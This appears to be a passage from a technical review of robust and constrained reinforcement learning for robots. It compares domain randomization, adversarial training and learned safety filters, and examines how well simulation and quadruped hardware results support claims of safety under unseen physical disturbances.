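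Training with wider randomization doesn't reliably make agents perform better under shifted physics. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares four widths of randomization. The two widest overlapped with the test conditions but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. On one task, spinning an object with a finger, narrow randomization did well although every shifted test lay outside its range. These results are about reward rather than constraints, but they show that including a disturbance in the training range doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to handle it.

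Random variation can also be made pessimistic without an adversary. SPiDR, from As and colleagues, keeps domain randomization but charges the agent extra wherever the simulators disagree:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + k · v(s, a)

Here v measures how much the predicted next state varies across randomly drawn simulators, and k is a constant. The penalty compensates for the gap between simulated and real cost. As and colleagues prove that this gap is at most γL/(1 − γ) times the average distance between simulated and real next states, where L is how steeply future cost can change with the state. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99L, so even a small error at each step can use up the cost budget. If the penalty is large enough to cover the true error, a policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it in reality.

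In the reported experiments, SPiDR consistently satisfied its constraints on three sets of simulated tasks. But its penalty depends on disagreement among the simulators. If none of them includes a motor delay, they can all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty will be close to zero where the agent needs to be cautious.

The largest claimed reduction in violations comes from *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amiri, 2026). Its method, RADAR, trains a constrained agent with a Lagrangian min-max objective against attacks that build up over time. In lane keeping and power-grid voltage control, Amiri reports over 80 percent fewer safety violations than strong baselines under the strongest attacks, and up to 35 percent more worst-case reward, with a small loss in normal conditions.

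These figures are weak evidence about physical disturbances. The abstract describes policies as brittle to changes in "observations or dynamics" and gives one result for both, so the gain may come partly or wholly from resisting false sensor readings. A relative figure also doesn't show the actual risk. An 80 percent reduction could mean that the share of unsafe episodes fell from 50 percent to 10 percent, or from 5 percent to 1 percent.

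### From one type of disturbance to another

In the comparison by Queeney and colleagues, the action adversary never changed a body, but agents trained against it still coped with changed bodies to a degree that depended on the task. On the two quadruped tasks their costs were close to zero, while on the cart and walker tasks they stayed within budget less often than OTP agents. One possible reason for the difference is that a denser torso makes every motor less effective, which is similar to the effect of an adversary that cancels some of the agent's actions. A different pole length changes how fast the pole falls, which is less like a corrupted action.

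Yuan, Hall and colleagues found a similar limit in *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark suite for learned and conventional controllers. They trained one agent to balance a pole on a cart using RAP, whose adversaries disturbed the force on the cart, and trained another with random pole lengths. The RAP agent withstood random noise on its commands but was less robust when the pole length changed. The agent trained with random lengths handled that change better than an ordinarily trained one. Controllers built on an explicit model of the cart, even an inexact one, seemed less sensitive to pole length than the learned policies.

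That experiment measured how well the controllers balanced the pole. Yuan and colleagues used the suite to record constraint violations in a separate experiment, which compared safety filters and a model-based controller but did not include the RAP agent.

Training with randomly varied parameters transferred no better from one parameter to another. Agents trained with varied friction or pole mass stayed within budget in 55 percent of Queeney and colleagues' tests, compared with 51 percent for the standard agent. On the cart task, they exceeded the budget more often than the standard agent did.

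Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested a library of 17 robust algorithms under 273 settings that disturbed observations, actions, physics, timing and other parts of the task. Robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, which is another reason not to rely on transfer. The library includes RARL, which trains an adversary but has no cost limit. Its two robust methods for constrained problems, RAMU and SPiDR, do not train an adversary, so the library leaves out the kind of agent that Bossens or Li and colleagues trained.

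*Robust Gymnasium* doesn't fill the gap either. Gu and colleagues tested two constrained algorithms, CRPO and a later relative called PCRPO, on a simulated walker with random noise added to its actions or to the cost it observed. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 and was present in both training and testing, so it was not an unseen disturbance. CRPO deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO held up and sometimes did better with noise than without. (The appendix describes the noise in the action test as acting on the walker's observations, so even the type of disturbance is uncertain.)

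In the double-pendulum tests in *Taming the Adversary*, training against forces gave agents some robustness to changed masses, but the tests had no safety limit. Robustness also fades when disturbances of the same type go outside the training range. CoDRA fell under slightly stronger forces, and every method failed in Bossens's harshest grid test. The joint Bellman operator's tests did compare safety with that of adversarially trained Lagrangian agents, but the training adversary and the test disturbance both pushed on the torso, so the tests did not show whether safety transfers to other types of disturbance.

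### What an average can hide

R3C's overshoot and the tests by Queeney and colleagues both rely on average cost, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. The tests also use only ten episodes per environment, which is too few to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a policy has a cost of 60 in most episodes, but in one of twenty it fails immediately and has a cost of 1,000. Its true average is 107, which is over budget. Ten episodes have a 60 percent chance of containing no such failure, in which case the policy is judged safe with a measured cost of 60.

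Combining the test environments also hides failures in individual ones. A policy that meets the budget with nine torso lengths and breaks it with a tenth counts as safe in 90 percent of the tests, although it would violate the constraint of an RCMDP that included all ten. OTP's 87 percent could mean that most of its policies were safe everywhere, or that every policy failed somewhere. Domain randomization had uneven results of this kind on the two running tasks, where its violations occurred in environments outside its training range, which are the cases a robust constraint is supposed to cover.

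## What has been shown on real robots?

The evidence from real robots is much more limited than the evidence from simulation, because researchers can repeat the same push thousands of times in a simulator but usually test a real robot by pulling it with a rope or kicking it to see whether it falls. Almost all of the hardware evidence comes from four-legged robots.

Some of these robots carried out every action their policy chose. Others had a safety filter that could override the policy, so their results reflect the filter as much as the policy. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested walking policies without a filter. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) and *MAGICS* trained filters against an adversary.

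| Study | Robot and constraint | Adversary in training | Disturbance on hardware | Runs without a violation | Baseline on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Aliengo and A1; no safety constraint, only a bound on lost task reward | pushes of up to 100 newtons | kicks, pulls, falling objects; unmeasured | no count | none |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Spirit S40; only the feet may touch the ground | 50 newtons on the torso | pulls of up to about 70 newtons, partly beyond training | 7 of 10 | value-based filter; no filter |
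| same | same | same | uneven ground, unseen | 10 of 10 | same |
| same | Go2; same constraint | same | pulls of up to 215 newtons, partly beyond training | 8 of 10 | manufacturer's controller; no filter |
| *MAGICS* | Go2; must not fall | pulls of up to 50 newtons | pulls with a peak above 120 newtons, beyond training | one 25-second record | ISAACS |
| Wu and colleagues | Go2; must not fall, leave the field or cause a collision | an opponent that tries to make it fail | a human opponent, unseen | 8 of 10 attacking, 9 of 10 defending | four methods without a filter |
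| Oh and colleagues | Go2; must cross a gap and stay safe | up to 30 newtons on the torso | the gap alone | one pictured jump | none |

### An H∞ bound for walking

Random pushes don't depend on what the robot is doing, so they seldom topple it. Long and colleagues replaced them with an adversary that chooses a force based on the robot's state. Their cost C is the highest possible task reward minus the reward the robot earned for following its speed command, staying upright and keeping its height. A robot that walks too slowly incurs this cost even if it is safe.

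The training aims for a policy that, over a long run, satisfies

Σ_t E[ C(s_t) − η‖d(s_t)‖ ] < 0

where d is the adversary's force and η is a constant. If η = 0.02 and the intensities of the forces add up to 1,000, the cost must add up to less than 20. The adversary maximizes the same difference, so pushing harder benefits it only if the extra cost exceeds η times the extra force.

Enforcing this bound at every single step would be too strict, because a robot may still be stumbling after a shove has ended. The algorithm therefore uses a looser condition:

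C(s_t) − η‖d(s_t)‖ < V(s_t) − E[V(s_{t+1})]

V is the expected future cost. A step may exceed its allowance if it lowers V, and its allowance shrinks if it raises V. Summed over a long run, all the V terms cancel except the first and the last, so the bound still holds on average. This is DICARL's dissipation inequality in another notation, with V as the stored energy. During training, a Lagrange multiplier increases the weight of the inequality whenever the policy violates it.

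The method works much like a constrained agent, but it limits the robot's sensitivity to force rather than limiting a safety cost. One fall in a long run can average out. When nothing pushes the robot, any tracking error breaks the bound, because C is never negative. Training checks the bound only under the forces the adversary has learned, so it gives no guarantee against a kick.

The evidence that the adversary helps comes from simulation. Long and colleagues froze four trained policies and trained a new adversary from scratch against each, repeating every test 32 times. The policy trained with the full method withstood many attacks, while the others, including one trained on random forces, failed at the first. Training against an adversary without the H∞ bound was harmful on this task, producing a policy that failed immediately even under ordinary random pushes.

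The Aliengo robot climbed stairs and crossed slippery surfaces while people kicked it and pulled its trunk and legs. The smaller A1 stood on its hind legs while heavy objects hit it. These demonstrations show that the policies transfer to real machines, but without trial counts, measured forces or a comparison on the same robots with a policy trained on random disturbances, they can't establish that training against an adversary made the robots more robust.

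### The gameplay filter

The filter in ISAACS, by Hsu and colleagues, checks its plan against every disturbance within the bound. That is difficult for a quadruped with 36 state variables. Nguyen and colleagues check the plan against a single opponent, the adversary from training. Before the robot carries out an action from the task policy, the gameplay filter does the following:

1. It copies the robot's current state into a physics simulator.
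2. It simulates the proposed action, followed by the fallback controller, while the adversary pushes the robot throughout.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance before anything except a foot touches the ground, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

When this simulation takes longer than one control step, the filter makes a decision for several steps at once.

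The gameplay filter relies on the idea that a plan that beats the worst opponent also beats every other opponent. But the learned adversary may not be the worst, so the filter lacks the guarantee that ISAACS has. It does, however, need only one simulated future per decision, and it can use a full model of the robot. Requiring a stable stance mattered because fallback controllers that had learned only to avoid failure overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone had pulled on it.

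The S40 robot had to walk to a goal while a person tugged on it, and then walk across uneven ground. The value-based filter used for comparison intervenes when the estimated safety value falls below a threshold.

| Controller | Safe runs with pulls | Pulls withstood | Pulls withstood, up to about 55 newtons | Safe runs on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 |
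| Value-based filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, the weakest pull that toppled the robot peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the training limit of 50. With the value-based filter, the robot fell at 40 newtons.

The uneven ground is a better test of unseen disturbances, because training used only flat ground. If the gameplay filter and the value-based filter were equally safe, a gap as large as 10 against 5 would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. However, in successful runs, the robot took two and a half times as long to cross the uneven ground with the gameplay filter as without any filter.

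On the Go2, a task policy fell in all ten runs without the filter. Adding the filter kept the robot safe in eight runs, and the robot fell only under pulls of more than 100 newtons. The manufacturer's own walking controller did about as well without the filter, staying safe in seven of ten runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the only direct hardware comparison with domain randomization among these studies. They pulled the S40 from both sides, at low and high angles, and recorded the largest force in newtons that each controller withstood.

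| Controller | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained against the adversary | 100.5 | 150.3 | 121.6 | 121.9 |
| Same policy, with the standing pose once stable | 87.1 | 61.1 | 99.3 | 59.1 |
| Policy trained with domain randomization | 46.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 72.1 |
| Standing pose alone | 151.9 | 173.7 | 140.3 | 142.6 |

The adversarially trained policy withstood between 1.7 and 3.5 times as much force as the randomized one. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a random disturbance becomes exponentially less likely to produce the worst case as the number of directions it can act in grows. The result is weaker for the filter's actual fallback controller (second row), which switches to a fixed standing pose once the robot is stable. At one of the four angles, it withstood less force than the randomized policy. Each angle has only a single maximum,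 so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance.

### Leader and followers in MAGICS

ISAACS trains a critic, a controller and an adversary, and each of them updates as if the other two stood still. *MAGICS* gives them an order. The critic leads, the controller follows, and the adversary responds last. Let L be the critic's prediction error, and let ω, θ and ψ be the parameters of the critic, the controller and the adversary. The critic then follows the gradient

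dL/dω = ∂L/∂ω + (dθ/dω) ∂L/∂θ + (dψ/dω) ∂L/∂ψ

Ordinary training uses only the first term. The other two terms account for how every change to the critic alters the actions of the controller and the adversary, which in turn changes the critic's error. The adversary also has a higher learning rate than the controller.

Under the method's theorem, training converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, the adversary learns sufficiently faster than the controller, and the critic's steps become small relative to those of the adversary and controller. The theorem does not establish how close training must start, or whether the robot is safe at that equilibrium. Computing the extra terms exactly multiplies the computation per update by about 10.5 in the SAC-based version. An approximation reduces this factor to 1.8.

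In simulation, the full method improved on ordinary training by less with SAC than with an older base algorithm. On a pendulum task with SAC, controllers trained with the full method won 66.5 percent of games against the method's own adversaries. Controllers from ordinary training won 61.25 percent, and those trained with the faster adversary but without the critic's extra terms won 51.5 percent. With the older algorithm, the three win rates were 78.8, 59.6 and 36.4 percent, in the same order.

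MAGICS and ISAACS both trained in simulation with pulls of up to 50 newtons. Each then ran inside a value-based filter on a Go2 robot while a person tugged it from different directions. With MAGICS, the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, more than twice the training limit. With ISAACS, it fell even though the peak force was lower. The published force records cover one test of each controller, and the sequence of pulls differed between the two tests. Both controllers trained against an adversary, so the comparison is between two ways of doing so and does not show whether an adversary is needed.

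### Safety to Competence

The September 2026 study by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a hardware test of constrained policies under deliberate attack. A Go2 robot plays a touchdown game against a person, in which the attacker must reach a line before time runs out and the defender must stop the attacker. The robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The Safety to Competence (S2C) method has two stages. In the first, MAGICS trains a fallback controller and a safety critic against an opponent whose only objective is to make the robot fail. Together they form a filter of the early-intervening type that kept a simulated Go2 safe in all 50 trials under torso pushes. If the filter finds no action that the critic rates as safe, the fallback controller takes over.

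In the second stage, the attacker and defender learn the game in a simulator that passes every action through the filter. To keep them from adapting too closely to each other, 35 percent of the parallel games use earlier versions of the opponent. The same filter runs on the real robot, so the policy has already learned what it can do with the filter in place.

Wu and colleagues prove that this separation loses nothing if the filters are perfect, meaning that they block every unsafe action and leave every safe one unchanged. At an equilibrium of the filtered game, neither player can do better by switching to another safe policy, because the filter would let every action of that policy through and the player could already have used it in the filtered game. The result covers only opponents who also restrict themselves to safe actions, and a learned filter is never perfect. In simulation, S2C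 still broke a safety rule in 10 to 12 percent of games.

The simulations show why the filter has to be present during training. Of the four comparison methods, one ends an episode at the first violation, one subtracts a penalty from the reward, and two keep expected violations within a budget, one through constrained policy optimization (CPO) and the other through PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Wu and colleagues tested each method alone and with the S2C filter added after training. The table gives the percentage of attack-and-defence games won, then the percentage of games without a violation.

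| Method | No filter | Filter added after training | Filter present in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 68.1 / 69.7 | 46.0 / 69.1 | |
| Reward penalty | 51.4 / 68.9 | 41.6 / 76.6 | |
| CPO | 22.3 / 46.9 | 30.6 / 71.4 | |
| PPO with multiplier | 63.0 / 67.6 | 49.5 / 75.7 | |
| S2C | | | 77.5 / 87.9 |

Adding the filter afterwards made three of the four methods safer, but three of them also won considerably less often. Those policies kept proposing actions that the filter blocked.

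A second simulated game, in which both robots try to score, measured how badly the strongest opponent could beat each method. That opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points against S2C and by 54 to 75 points against the other methods. But this opponent came from the methods in the experiment, and nobody trained a new attacker against the frozen S2C policy.

The hardware trials pitted each unfiltered method and S2C against a human, ten times in each role.

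| Method | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: safe runs | Defending: line held until time ran out | Defending: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO with multiplier | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

CPO broke a safety rule in every attacking trial and in no defending trial, so its 50 percent safe rate is an average of 0 percent when attacking and 100 percent when defending. When defending, it stayed safe by walking passively across the field without challenging the human, who won every time.

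The difference between S2C and CPO in attack is too large to be due to chance. S2C and early termination, the simplest of the four methods, differ by two runs out of ten in attack and one in defence. The human also moved differently against each policy, so the methods were not tested under the same conditions. When the robot attacked, the human's peak speed averaged 2.14 metres per second against S2C and 0.74 against PPO with a multiplier, so S2C achieved its higher safe rate against a faster opponent.

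These results count against cost budgets in competitive play, but they don't show why. Wu and colleagues didn't test the other methods with a filter on hardware, so the trials can't separate the effect of having a filter from the effect of training with it in place. Only the simulated comparison offers evidence on that question.

### A filter that makes the robot jump

Oh and colleagues designed a safety filter that requires the robot to reach a target safely and then stay there safely. A filter that only prevents failure can keep a robot safe at a gap by never letting it cross. If the filter also requires the robot to reach the far side, it may still allow a jump that ends in a fall just after landing.

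Training has two steps. The first finds the states on the far side from which the robot can stay upright and in place despite the adversary. The second finds the states from which the robot can reach one of those landings, and it treats every other landing as a failure. If the values were exact, the filter would keep the robot in states from which it can still succeed against every permitted disturbance, apart from some borderline cases.

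In simulation, a Go2 had to cross a 25-centimetre gap while an adversary pushed its torso with up to 30 newtons. The task policy only walked towards the far side, so the filter had to produce the jump. Each filter ran for 1,000 episodes.

| What the filter requires | Crossed | Avoided failure | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.7% |
| Avoid failure and reach the far side | 87.4% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
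| Avoid failure, reach the far side and stay safe | 89.7% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

The improvement from 63.3 to 86.9 percent is convincing, but all these figures come from simulation, and the researchers had trained the adversary for these filters rather than testing an unseen disturbance. The learned filter also still failed 13 percent of the time, so it is far from the exact filter in the theorem. On hardware, the Go2 crossed the gap, landed and stayed upright. The published result is a sequence of pictures that shows no pushes, gives no number of attempts and includes no comparison with another filter. The study's car-racing results come from a simulator without disturbances, where the filter overtook about ten opponents per race and avoided collisions in 98 percent of races.

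### Estimating the disturbance on board

All of these filters assume a fixed disturbance bound, which a robot on ice may exceed undetected. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) lets the bound change while the robot runs. Its filter for the Unitree Go1 uses a simplified model of the robot and treats the model's errors as an adversary. It estimates the size of those errors from recent states and actions. If the floor is slippery, the estimate rises and the filter keeps the robot farther from obstacles. The safety values come from reachability analysis, so they don't rely on a learned adversary that could miss an attack, but the guarantee depends on the estimated bound being large enough.

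*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, without an adversary. A physical model predicts how the robot's momentum should change under gravity and its own motor torques. Any difference from the measured change must come from outside forces or errors in the model, and the policy receives this difference as an input. The outside forces grew stronger over the course of training. The real robot then adjusted its posture to uneven loads in its hands, which it had never carried in training, and followed speed commands better than with a policy that lacked this input. Lyu and colleagues measured how well the robot followed commands, not whether it violated constraints, so their result is about performance. It suggests that a robot able to sense a steady force needs less protection against worst-case disturbances.

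### Small samples and human pushes

A method that is safe in ten runs out of ten could still have a true failure rate as high as about 26 percent. If S2C's true safe rate in attack is 80 percent and early termination's is 60 percent, an experiment would need about 80 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Samples of ten are understandable because falls damage robots and trials take time, but they can establish only large effects.

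People never push the same way twice, and more runs wouldn't solve that problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they could not reproduce identical conditions and that their hardware comparisons are only rough. Peak force also leaves out how long a push lasted. If a 15-kilogram robot could slide freely, 120 newtons would change its speed by 0.8 metres per second in a tenth of a second and by 4 metres per second in half a second. A motorized winch with a recorded force profile could give every controller the same pull, with the controllers tested in random order. In the touchdown game, the human opponent has to be free to react, but it would help if they did not know which policy was running.

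Human pushes are also unlikely to be the worst a robot could face. Shi and colleagues could not reproduce their learned forces on a real quadruped, and Kobayashi's LiRA used only virtual forces that the robot's own motors could imitate.

Of the experiments in the table, only the pulls on the S40 compared an adversarially trained controller on hardware with one trained on random disturbances of the same strength. In the touchdown game, all five methods used the same domain randomization, which makes the comparison between them fair but doesn't show how well randomization would work alone.

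### Cost budgets on hardware

None of these experiments trained a policy to stay within a cost budget under adversarial forces and then measured its cost on a real robot. Most count any fall or collision as a failure, which is a stepwise constraint. The race car and quadruped policies of As and colleagues had a cost budget but trained without an adversary, while LiRA used an adversary but no budget. The CPO and Lagrangian policies in the touchdown game had both, since they learned against an opponent that wins when the robot breaks a rule. However, that opponent was another robot rather than a force or a fault, and it could also win by playing well.

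Such a test would need far more than ten runs, because a policy that exceeds its budget through rare falls could easily pass a short test.
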